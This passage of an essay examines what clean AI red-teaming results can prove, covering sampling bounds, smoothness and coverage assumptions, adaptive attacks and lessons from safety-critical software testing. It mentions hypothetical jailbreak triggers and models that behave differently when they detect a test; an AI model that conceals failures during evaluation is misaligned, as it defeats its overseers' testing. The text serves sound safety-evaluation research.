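# Smoothness and coverage assumptions in concluding safety from unsuccessful red-teaming

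## What is inferred from a clean red-teaming result

Red-teaming an AI system means searching, by hand or with programs, for inputs that make it behave badly. An input might be a request typed to a chatbot, or a web page that an AI agent reads during a task. The bad behaviour might be giving instructions for making a weapon, or running a command without permission. A *clean result* is a round of testing that finds no bad behaviour of the kind sought. Developers publish their safety evaluations as evidence that a model is fit to release, and regulators have begun to rely on them, as Kaur observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026).

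Inferring that a system is safe because testers found no failures requires assumptions about smoothness and coverage. *Smoothness* is the assumption that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, so that the result of one test is evidence about nearby inputs. *Coverage* is how much of the relevant input space lies near a tested input, under a stated definition of nearness. Researchers' disagreements about the value of a clean result are often about one of these two.

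The term "red team" comes from American military simulations of the Cold War, in which red stood for the enemy and blue for the home side. Security professionals borrowed it for staged break-ins to buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, an article from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, followed a public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON, where the organisers invited thousands of people to coax eight language models into errors and leaks. Most of this was prompting, which some experts cited in the article consider more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST covers both, defining *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as any structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The comparison with software is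 useful because software testers have long had to say what they can conclude from a passed test.

Red-teaming also differs from benchmarking, which gives every system the same fixed set of test questions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a key advantage of red teams is that they can tailor their inputs to the system being tested and search for the worst case.

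### Random, spread-out and adversarial tests

The *failure set* of a system is the set of all inputs on which it behaves badly. A language model usually samples its answers at random, so it may refuse a prompt on one try and give a harmful answer on the next. Each prompt therefore has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that one sampled answer to it is bad, and a tester has to choose a threshold above which the prompt counts as failing.

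The choice matters more than one might expect. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out that a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1% gives at least one bad answer in 392 tries about 98% of the time. A tester who samples once will almost always record that prompt as clean, and a tester who samples 392 times almost never will. They also put 160 unmodified "harmful" prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older model from Meta, at a setting that makes its answers unusually random. With 50 answers per prompt, 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts and model with one answer each, though it used a different judge, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. (Some of the prompts were also fairly innocent questions about dating apps.)

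The *failure rate* is the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to bad behaviour. The same system can have different failure rates under the *test distribution*, which gives how likely each input is in testing, and the *deployment distribution*, which gives how likely each input is in real use.

One way to choose test inputs is random sampling, in which testers draw each input independently from the test distribution. A course reading on software testing from MIT gives the example of a factory that tests 1% of its hard drives and infers the defect rate of the whole lot. Its other example is opening a refrigerator a thousand times in a day to simulate ten years of use. According to the reading, such methods assume "continuity or uniformity", and random testing works less well for finding bugs in software. The refrigerator test relies more on that assumption than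 the hard drive test does. A random draw is enough to estimate the share of bad drives in a lot, whatever made them bad, but a thousand openings in a day can stand in for ten years of use only if the hinge wears the same way in both cases.

In spread-out testing, testers choose inputs that leave no large gap. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, describe how engineers do this for a car's brakes. They divide the range of speeds into bands, say 0 to 5 km/h, 5 to 30, 30 to 80 and 80 to 200, and test one speed from each. This makes sense only if every speed in a band would give the same result, so that a test at 35 km/h also shows what would happen at 72. Software testers call this premise the uniformity hypothesis. Gaudel and Le Gall (2008), in *Testing Data Types Implementations from Algebraic Specifications*, state it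 formally. The tester divides all possible tests into subsets and assumes that a system which passes one test in a subset passes them all. This is a smoothness assumption that applies within each subset but not across subsets. Gaudel and Le Gall add that every testing method assumes something about the system, whether or not it says so, since "a totally erratic system, or a diabolic one" can pass any set of tests and fail afterwards.

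*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), which covers machines such as cars and aircraft, lists several measures of how well tests are spread across the input space. The simplest is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. This is easy to picture when the inputs are a car's speed and the road's friction, but for prompts somebody has to define the space first. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles, and measures how much of it an automated attacker fills. The paper presents these axes as one practical choice among many. The model may well process two prompts in the same cell very differently, even if the grid's designers consider them similar.

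The third method is adversarial search, in which the searcher uses the result of each test to choose the next, moving towards inputs that seem closer to causing a failure. Searches of this kind led to research on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly, by deliberate search, so that a model that handled the original correctly now fails. Adversarial search usually finds more failures. *CART* (2026) compares an adaptive attacker with a replay of the stored prompts that the attacker started from. The adaptive attacker usually got the higher failure rate, by an amount that depended on the model under attack.

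A failure rate from an adaptive attacker reflects the attacker as much as the system, and it does not estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure. If an expert sends a hundred probes and chooses each in light of the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because the probes are not independent. A second trial requires running the whole procedure again from the start, with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over from the first.

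### Rare, hard to find, absent

People draw at least three different conclusions from a clean result, and often fail to distinguish them. One is that bad behaviour is *rare in ordinary use*, meaning that the failure rate under the deployment distribution is low. Another is that it is *hard to find* for an attacker with a given level of skill, budget and access to the system. The strongest is that it is *absent*, meaning that the failure set is empty.

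If a chatbot has no failures, ordinary users won't meet any and attackers won't find any. If it does have failures, how rarely users meet them doesn't determine how hard they are for attackers to find. For example, a chatbot might drop all its restrictions when a message contains one particular string of forty characters. No ordinary user will ever type the string, so the failure is rare, but anyone who has read the string on a forum can trigger it easily. Another chatbot might give dangerous advice about drug doses to people who ask in Tagalog. An English-speaking attacker may search for months without noticing, while ordinary users in Manila meet the failure every day.

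Corso and colleagues report that the kind of system they study is usually considered safe if testers found no failure after adequate exploration of the possible disturbances, or if the estimated probability of failure is low enough. The second criterion means that failures are rare. The first leans towards saying that there are none, and how close it comes to that depends entirely on what "adequate" means.

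Testing can't establish the absence of failures without some further premise. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a program that promptly returns 0 on every input except one, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of test inputs, some program of this kind has its bad input outside the set. Trying every input is impractical for a language model, even though it reads only a limited amount of text at once and so has finitely many possible inputs. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers already has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 quintillion, and there are far more possible short paragraphs of English.

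The weaker conclusions don't follow automatically either. Bengio and colleagues write that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". They explain that bugs often escape detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources, and that coverage depends on the team's membership and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that red-teaming works well for finding vulnerabilities, though red teams sometimes miss them, and that human experts and attack algorithms consistently get harmful behaviour out of the most advanced systems. A completely clean result on such a system is therefore some reason to suspect that the search was inadequate.

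Testers can check their search with a *positive control*, a system known to have the flaw. They attack it with the same procedure to measure how often the procedure would catch the flaw. In Kaur's illustrative example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of flawed systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a 90% probability if the system is acceptable and 10% if it is flawed. The ratio of these probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*, is 9, so a clean result should multiply the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds, the ratio is 1 and a clean result provides no evidence, however strong the attack looked. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeded against them.

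### The inference, premise by premise

Written out for the strongest conclusion, the argument from a clean result goes like this:

1. The testers ran the system on a set of inputs and recorded no bad behaviour.
2. If the system had behaved badly on any of those inputs, the testers would have recorded it.
3. Every input in the space of interest lies within some distance *r* of a tested input. (This is the coverage premise.)
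4. If the system behaves well on an input, it behaves well on everything within distance *r* of that input. (This is the smoothness premise.)
5. So the system behaves well throughout the space of interest.
6. Everything that users and attackers will send belongs to that space, and the system will treat it as it would have done in the test.
7. So the system will not behave badly in use.

Premise 2 is often false because the person or program judging the answers can overlook a bad one, and sampling one answer per prompt will usually miss a bad answer that comes up one time in a hundred. Premise 6 fails if the system can distinguish a test from real use.

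Premises 3 and 4 must use the same *r*, so a claim of good coverage means little without stating how far from a tested input a pass still holds. For numerical outputs, the standard way to state this uses the *Lipschitz constant*, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a harm score has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 and any score above 1 counts as a failure. If an input scores 0.4, every input within 6 units of it also passes, because the score can rise by at most 0.6 over that distance.

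A pass-or-fail verdict cannot be smooth in this sense. Unless the system always passes or always fails, the verdict changes somewhere, and premise 4 is false at that border. A spread-out search needs a weaker form of smoothness, which supports the same conclusion. A *failure region* is a connected or clustered part of the failure set, as opposed to an isolated failing input. The weaker premise is that every failing input belongs to a failure region too large to fit in the gaps between the tests. If so, any failure would mean that some tested input lies in a failure region, which premise 1 rules out.

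The other two conclusions rest on partly different premises. To conclude that failures are rare in ordinary use, testers can draw inputs at random and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate under the test distribution, without assuming coverage or smoothness. They then need a *linking assumption*, a premise that lets a failure rate measured on the test distribution bound the rate on the deployment distribution. Kaur shows why with an extreme case in which all the failures are in a region that the tests almost never visit and users visit almost all the time. The tests would find no failures, yet nearly every user would encounter one. To conclude that failures are hard for a given attacker to find, testers need to have searched at least as well as that attacker will, which depends on their skill and budget as well as their inputs.

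### A grid with a hundred failures

A toy example shows how the shape of the failure set affects what can be inferred from a clean result. A system has two input settings, each a whole number from 1 to 100, so its 10,000 possible inputs form a square grid. Exactly 100 of these inputs cause failures. In one version of the system, the failures form a solid 10-by-10 block somewhere in the grid, and in the other they are scattered at random across it.

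If a tester draws 100 cells at random, allowing repeats, each draw misses the failures with probability 0.99, so all 100 miss with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This probability is the same whether the failing cells form a block or are scattered, because it depends only on how many there are. Random sampling therefore needs no smoothness premise, but a clean result also does not change the odds between the two arrangements.

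Now let the tester lay out the hundred tests regularly, in rows 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and in the same columns. Any ten neighbouring rows include exactly one of the tested rows, and the same goes for columns. So the block contains exactly one tested cell wherever it lies, and the tester always finds it. The regular layout does nothing special for the scattered cells. All 100 of them have to land among the 9,900 untested cells for the tester to miss them, and the probability of that is about 36%. (The small difference from 37% comes from ruling out repeats.)

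Suppose the tester began by thinking three possibilities equally likely: no failures at all, a block, and a scatter. After a clean random sample, their probabilities are about 58%, 21% and 21%. After a clean regular layout, they are about 73%, 0% and 27%. The same hundred tests give more confidence that there are no failures when laid out regularly, but only because the regular layout rules out the block. A tester who was already sure that any failures would be scattered would gain nothing from the regular layout.

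The regular layout can also miss failures that are connected. If the 100 failing cells fill a single row, the layout misses them 90% of the time, because it tests only ten of the hundred rows. Random sampling misses them 37% of the time. For the regular layout to find failures reliably, they must form a region that is thick in every direction. The largest untested square in the layout is 9 cells by 9, so it always catches a 10 by 10 block but misses a randomly placed 9 by 9 block about 19% of the time.

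Local search, in which a tester finds one failure and explores around it, depends on shape even more. Suppose the tester tries the eight cells around a failing cell. In the block, at least three of them fail, and all eight do unless the failing cell is on the block's edge. In the scattered version, there is only about an 8% chance that any of them fails, almost the same as for eight cells anywhere else.

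Then the system goes into use, and the users care about only one small patch of the square, 10 cells by 10. If the failures are scattered, the patch holds one failing cell on average, and about 1% of requests fail. More than a third of such patches hold no failing cell, and the worst of the hundred patches that tile the square usually holds four or five. Still, the 1% failure rate over the whole square is a decent guide to the rate in the patch.

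If the failures form a block, the same 1% average is a poor guide to what users will experience, because every request fails in the patch that coincides with the block and none fail in most other patches. Clustering makes failures easy for a spread-out search to find, but it also makes an average failure rate unreliable when applied to other inputs. The tester who sampled at random had a 37% chance of passing a system that would then fail for every one of its users. The regular layout would have caught that system with the same number of tests, provided the failures came in pieces at least ten cells wide.

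## The view that testing bounds only the sampled failure rate

In the toy example, a tester who drew cells at random had a 37% chance of missing every failure, whether the failures formed a block or were scattered. The statistical view of red-teaming starts from the fact that their arrangement made no difference. It holds that finding no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate under the distribution the tests came from, and that any stronger conclusion needs extra premises.

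The view is attractive because it assumes little. Neighbouring inputs can behave in unrelated ways, and the testers don't need to know why the system fails or how large the input space is. Five hundred random draws bound the failure rate over all English paragraphs as tightly as over a grid of 10,000 cells. The testers do need to draw inputs independently from a distribution they can describe, and to recognise failures.

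### The rule of three

If the failure rate is *p*, one random input passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high failure rate would make a clean run very unlikely. By convention, testers rule out the rates that would give a clean run less than a 5% chance, so the highest rate they can't rule out solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

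AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. No failures in 520 independent draws gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. No failures in 2,100 gives 0.14%, or one in 701. Kaur reports both figures, and they are correct. (The 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's audit. That set consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so a perfect score on it would not show that a model refuses harmful requests.)

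The "95% confidence" attached to such a bound means that a system with a failure rate above 0.57% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the rate is below 0.57% is a different quantity, which depends on what the tester believed before testing. It is close to 95% for a tester who began by thinking every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely.

The bound is also an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, explains that regulators require the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers of a trial with no adverse events to ask how thorough the detection methods were. The same question applies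 to the person or program judging a chatbot's answers. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the bound doubles, so 0 observed failures in 520 allows a rate of up to 1.1%.

The bound is less reassuring the more a system is used. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.14% would have a 5% chance of passing 2,100 tests in a row, but it would fail on about 140,000 of 100 million daily requests.

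### Why nobody can test for a billion hours

Safety engineers faced this problem well before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. The number isn't absurd, because each aircraft carries many critical systems, and they estimated that at this rate one system would have roughly a one in ten chance of a single such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years.

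They asked what an observer should expect of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. Suppose failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour. The chance of surviving another *t* hours is then e^(−λt). An observer who starts out treating every value of λ as equally credible will, after the clean run, weight each value by *t*₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of survival over those weights gives

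P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀/(*t* + *t*₀).

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours, it must have run for 10⁹ hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that the starting belief is unrealistic, so they also tried more informed ones. In their example, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it is tested for a thousand hours. One starting belief that meets this requirement after a failure-free test already puts the chance at 46% before the test. The test raises it by only four percentage points, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the starting belief.

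Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester with one copy of the system would wait more than a million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would be 114 years.

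There is an exception for systems that receive inputs much more slowly than testers can run them. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs the system will face, and the total test time depends on that number and how long each test takes. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They thought few real-time control systems would qualify. The exception matters for AI because testers of a language model can often run prompts in parallel, much faster than any one user could send them, though a popular model also receives many inputs.

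Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the debate after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Cheaper computers had made much longer tests feasible, but they wrote that in a very long test, other doubts outweigh the statistical one, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

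Engineers have also tried to get around this limit by multiplying failure rates. If each of three separately written programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two of them should fail together only about three times in 10¹⁰ hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test whether the failures are independent. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show none, and the engineers would believe the system several hundred times more reliable than it was. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. A developer who multiplies a language model's failure rate by that of the filter checking its output also assumes that the two fail independently.

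Repairs also make it harder to bound the failure rate. Red teams usually find something, the developers fix it, and the team tries again. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to become confident that it hasn't seems to be another long run without a failure caused by the fix. Strictly, the count of tests without a failure goes back to zero each time the model changes, unless the developers can argue that the new version is no worse than the old.

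### Starting from partial knowledge

Most engineers have some grounds for confidence before testing begins. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use those grounds without claiming to know more. The assessor states a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the design goal has been met", and calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with it.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars are at least as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An earlier RAND Corporation analysis gave 275 million miles, which is the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). Under Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times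 safer than people needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

Writing the beliefs as odds shows why. Being 95% confident means odds of 19 to 1. The first assessor starts at 9 to 1, so the clean miles must multiply the odds by only 2.1. The second starts at 1 to 9, so they must multiply the odds by 171. In the least favourable case, all the remaining doubt lies just above the claimed rate, where clean miles remove it most slowly.

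However long the test, the method never supports a claim of better safety than the design goal. If the assessor has no reason to think the cars exceed the goal, the least favourable case assumes that if they meet it, they do so with no margin. The sceptic may find this unsatisfying, since the reassurance depends on a number that doesn't come from the test itself, but the number is stated openly and others can dispute it.

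### How far a clean result should move the odds

Kaur brings this reasoning to AI red-teaming by comparing two hypotheses. On one the model fails at rate *p*, and on the other it fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, in favour of the better model, is

[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and *p* = 1%, this ratio is 13.7, so a clean result is strong evidence that the model is the better one. With *p* = 0.1%, it is 1.3, which is hardly evidence at all, because even the worse model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

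Kaur calculates how many clean prompts would multiply the odds by a given factor. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, they need the factor of 100 in the last column.

| Failure rate of the worse model | Clean prompts for a factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
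| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

If no one can run more than 100,000 prompts, a test that finds no failures can't even double the odds in favor of the better model when the worse model's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for harms that rare, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and find another kind of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim to know the true rate for any category of harm, such as help with biological weapons.

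The exact boundary is less solid than the principle behind it, because it depends on the testing budget and on the better model chosen for comparison. Ten million prompts would lower the boundary a hundredfold. The choice of model matters much less. If the better model never failed, instead of failing half as often as the worse one, the boundary would fall only from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 144,000.

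Kaur correctly finds that, at a 1% failure rate with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single observed failure. Both results favour the better model, the single failure by nearly 7 to 1, because the worse model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 and the better one two or three times. A single failure counts against the model in this comparison only when the worse rate is below about 0.27%.

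### What counts as one test

All of these calculations assume independent tests, but red-teamers often write many versions of the same prompt. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of variants and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If every family passed or failed as a whole, there would be only 21 independent tests, and the bound would be about 13%.

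So the smoothness that a spread-out search relies on makes testing near-duplicates less informative. The more similarly the model responds to similar prompts, the less the sampler learns from each extra variant.

Sampling several answers to one prompt raises a related problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) distinguishes the distribution of inputs that elicit harm from the distribution of a model's outputs for any one input. Kaur shows how a published result can fail to separate the two. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the rate per response, which is closer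 to what users experience.

If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, a longer run of clean tests can eventually lower the assessor's most cautious level of confidence. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, modelled tests in which one result makes the same result more likely next time. At the extreme, every test has the same result as the first, so a system that fails one time in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing the whole series, whether it has ten tests or ten million. For a hypothetical assessor with a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated, the most cautious level of confidence rose as clean tests accumulated, peaked and then fell towards zero.

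This counterintuitive result follows from the assumption that every system has some small failure rate. A good but imperfect system should eventually fail if the tests are independent, so an extremely long run without failures starts to look like evidence that they are not. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results suggesting that the effect is much weaker if the assessor allows some chance that the software has no faults.

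Adaptive red-teaming is an extreme case of dependence. If an expert settles early on a mistaken idea of where the model is weak, the remaining probes may all target the wrong places. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, which gives a much weaker bound. A hundred independent clean prompts would bound the failure rate at 3%, whereas one clean campaign only bounds the success rate of such campaigns at 95%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 independent clean campaigns.

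One clean campaign can still be valuable evidence. In Kaur's illustrative example, it has a likelihood ratio of 9. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match that ratio if the worse model fails one time in a thousand. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems instead of 10%, five clean campaigns together would provide less evidence than one does in Kaur's example.

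A positive control measures a campaign's success rate against flawed systems, but the estimate is rough unless the team repeats the campaign many times. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten independent campaigns are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. If the success rate is 74% against flawed systems and 10% against acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio of a clean campaign falls from 9 to about 3.5.

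The control must also resemble the system under test. A team that is very good at finding flaws its colleagues planted may still be poor at finding flaws that arose in training. Kaur adds that if the real model behaves differently when it detects a test, success against the control will overstate the team's chance of finding the real model's flaws.

### From one distribution to another

A valid bound on the failure rate under a team's test distribution does not by itself limit the failure rate in use, as Kaur's extreme case showed. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, noting that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another.

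The simplest linking assumption is that no input is more than *c* times as likely in deployment as in testing. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in testing and *P*(*x*) its probability in deployment, with *P*(*x*) ≤ *cQ*(*x*) for every input. Adding up both sides over the failure set gives

deployment failure rate ≤ *c* × test failure rate.

With *c* = 100, finding no failures on 520 prompts is consistent with a deployment failure rate of up to 57%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 30,000 prompts with no failures.

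The first figure is so weak because the test prompts may barely resemble what users send. If 1% of the test prompts are in Tagalog and the developers release the chatbot to people who write only in Tagalog, only about five of the 520 prompts resemble anything these users will send, and the other 515 are effectively irrelevant to how often the chatbot will fail for them.

The assumption also fails if users send even one kind of input that the testers could never have drawn, because no finite *c* is then large enough. A fixed list of prompts is the extreme case. Running all 520 prompts in AdvBench shows what the model did on those 520, but it supports a failure rate for other prompts only if the list is a fair sample of a specified larger population. A weaker version of the assumption lets the ratio exceed *c* for a small share δ of deployment traffic, which adds δ to the bound. With *c* =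 10 and δ = 2%, zero failures in 520 tests allow a deployment failure rate of up to 7.7%.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) treats the same problem for protection systems, where engineers can sort demands into classes and compare how often each class occurs in testing and in operation. Using classes makes the ratio of these two frequencies much easier to estimate. However, the tests within each class must be representative of real demands in that class, which is a substantial assumption for a class like "medical questions".

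Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Measured by shared words, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. A neural measure gave 0.19 and 0.055. By Kaur's distance measures, the two benchmarks were also about as far from each other as from the real queries.

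These numbers can't be converted into a value of *c*, because they measure how similar the texts are, not how probable each one is, and a model may treat two dissimilar texts the same way. Unsurprisingly, most people don't ask chatbots the things on a list of harmful requests. Kaur states that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might be much closer to what real attackers send, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

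A developer might reply that the mismatch is deliberate and errs on the safe side, since a model that refuses hundreds of harmful requests should do even better on ordinary ones. This reply relies on a different linking assumption, that deployment is no worse than testing. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much further testing a self-driving car needs under such an assumption when it moves to a new city after 69 million miles without a death, the amount that satisfied their confident assessor. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further testing to support the same claim there. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of a car that moves from winter to summer driving, in which 1,000 clean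 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones at 90% confidence that summer is no worse.

Rain and darkness make driving harder in ways that engineers can measure. For language models, it is more doubtful that test prompts are harder than the requests the model will receive in use, particularly when the prompts come from a public benchmark. Developers may have trained the model to refuse those exact prompts, which would make them easier for it than requests in use.

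The most direct way to obtain the deployment distribution is to deploy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a method that Bishop and colleagues call confidence bootstrapping. The operator starts with a limited release and expands it as failure-free use accumulates, so that the risk is small while there is little evidence. This method suits failures that society can survive once, but it offers little reassurance where the first failure would be a catastrophe.

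### When an attacker chooses the input

Some would object that failure rates are irrelevant to security because attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Random tests would almost never include a forty-character string that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, but an attacker who knows the string can send it every time. In terms of the linking assumption, the attacker makes a failing input far more likely than it was in testing, so *c* has no useful limit.

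The objection is right when someone already has a working attack, and no number of random tests answers it. Kaur reaches a similar result about whether any procedure can make a model produce a given harmful output. If the output is rare enough, a clean benchmark result is almost equally likely whether or not the model can produce it, while one reproducible example practically settles that it can.

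But an attacker has to find the attack first, and if they search by blind trial, the failure rate determines how long that takes. An attacker who draws 100 prompts from the test distribution and uses whichever works succeeds at most 100 times as often as one who draws a single prompt, so the factor *c* = 100 can represent a budget of 100 blind attempts. After a test of 520 prompts with no failures, the bound of 57% applies to this attacker's chance of success, and an exact calculation lowers it to 44%.

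The failure rate matters even more when an attacker sends the same prompt repeatedly. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of eliciting a harmful answer on each try, the chance of at least one harmful answer passes 50% after 693 tries and reaches 63% after 1,000. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) proposes a method for predicting a lower bound on the number of tries before a given prompt produces an unsafe answer, and suggests using these predictions to set usage limits.

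A tester could also sample attackers instead of prompts by treating each independent campaign as one draw. If 59 campaigns all failed, that would support the claim that fewer than 5% of *comparable* campaigns succeed. But real attackers may have more time than the red team had, and they learn from one another. Once one posts a working prompt on a forum, later attacks are no longer independent, and the success rate may rise suddenly with no change to the model.

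Skilled attackers also do better than attackers who choose inputs at random, because they use a partial success to decide what to try next. How much this helps them depends on whether failures cluster, and a count of random samples without failures gives no information about that.

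## The view that failures fill regions a spread search would meet

The statistical bounds are weak because they hold whatever the shape of the failure set. Many software testers think they can also assume that failures come in groups, because a fault such as a wrong number in a table or a missing check seldom affects just one input. If a shop's till has too high a tax rate for children's shoes, it will overcharge for every pair, and a tester who buys one item of each kind will notice. On this view, the spread of the tests matters more than their number, and a clean result from a search that tried every kind of input is good evidence that there are no failures to find.

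### Why failures cluster in ordinary software

Paul Ammann and John Knight mapped the inputs that triggered some real faults in programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment (Knight, *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, 1987). The programs all read a list of radar points. Ammann and Knight varied two of a program's input numbers across a fine grid, held the rest fixed and marked every grid point that gave a wrong answer. The failures formed solid patches, with no right answers inside them at the resolution of the grid. But one of the two patches they published had more than ten billion times the area of the other.

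They also tested how often a small change to a failing input would stop the failure. They took inputs that made a program fail, moved every radar point by 0.001 in a random direction, on a scale from −40 to 40, and ran the program again. For four of the seven faults they tried, the program then almost always gave the right answer. For the other three, it still failed at least 92% of the time. The first four faults may well have had solid failure regions, but those regions were so thin in at least one direction that a spread-out search could easily miss them.

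Bishop, in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, plotted the failures from 30 faults in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. Every fault filled contiguous regions, though the regions were often angular and elongated. (Bishop admits that the programs were fairly simple and that many of the faults were large ones that the developers had caught before release.)

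Bishop also explains why this should happen. A program is a chain of functions. Suppose one link gives wrong results for a range of intermediate values, perhaps because a programmer misplaced the boundary between two calculations. If the earlier links are smooth, the inputs that lead to that range form a connected band. Later links may correct some of the errors, which removes parts of the band and leaves sharp corners. But if an earlier link is discontinuous and maps many inputs to the same value, the inputs that lead to the faulty range can lie in many separate places, so one mistake can produce many failure regions.

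### Blocks, strips and points

Chan and colleagues sorted failure sets into three patterns in 1996. A block is a compact region, a strip is long and narrow, and a point pattern consists of isolated inputs or tiny regions all over the input space. Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing*, give a faulty program for each, which in simplified form look like this:

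```
Block:  if 0 < x < 10 and 0 < y < 10:  z = x        (should be z = 2x)
        otherwise:                     z = 2y

Strip:  if y <= 0:                     z = x - 2y   (should test y <= 1)
        otherwise:                     z = x + 2y

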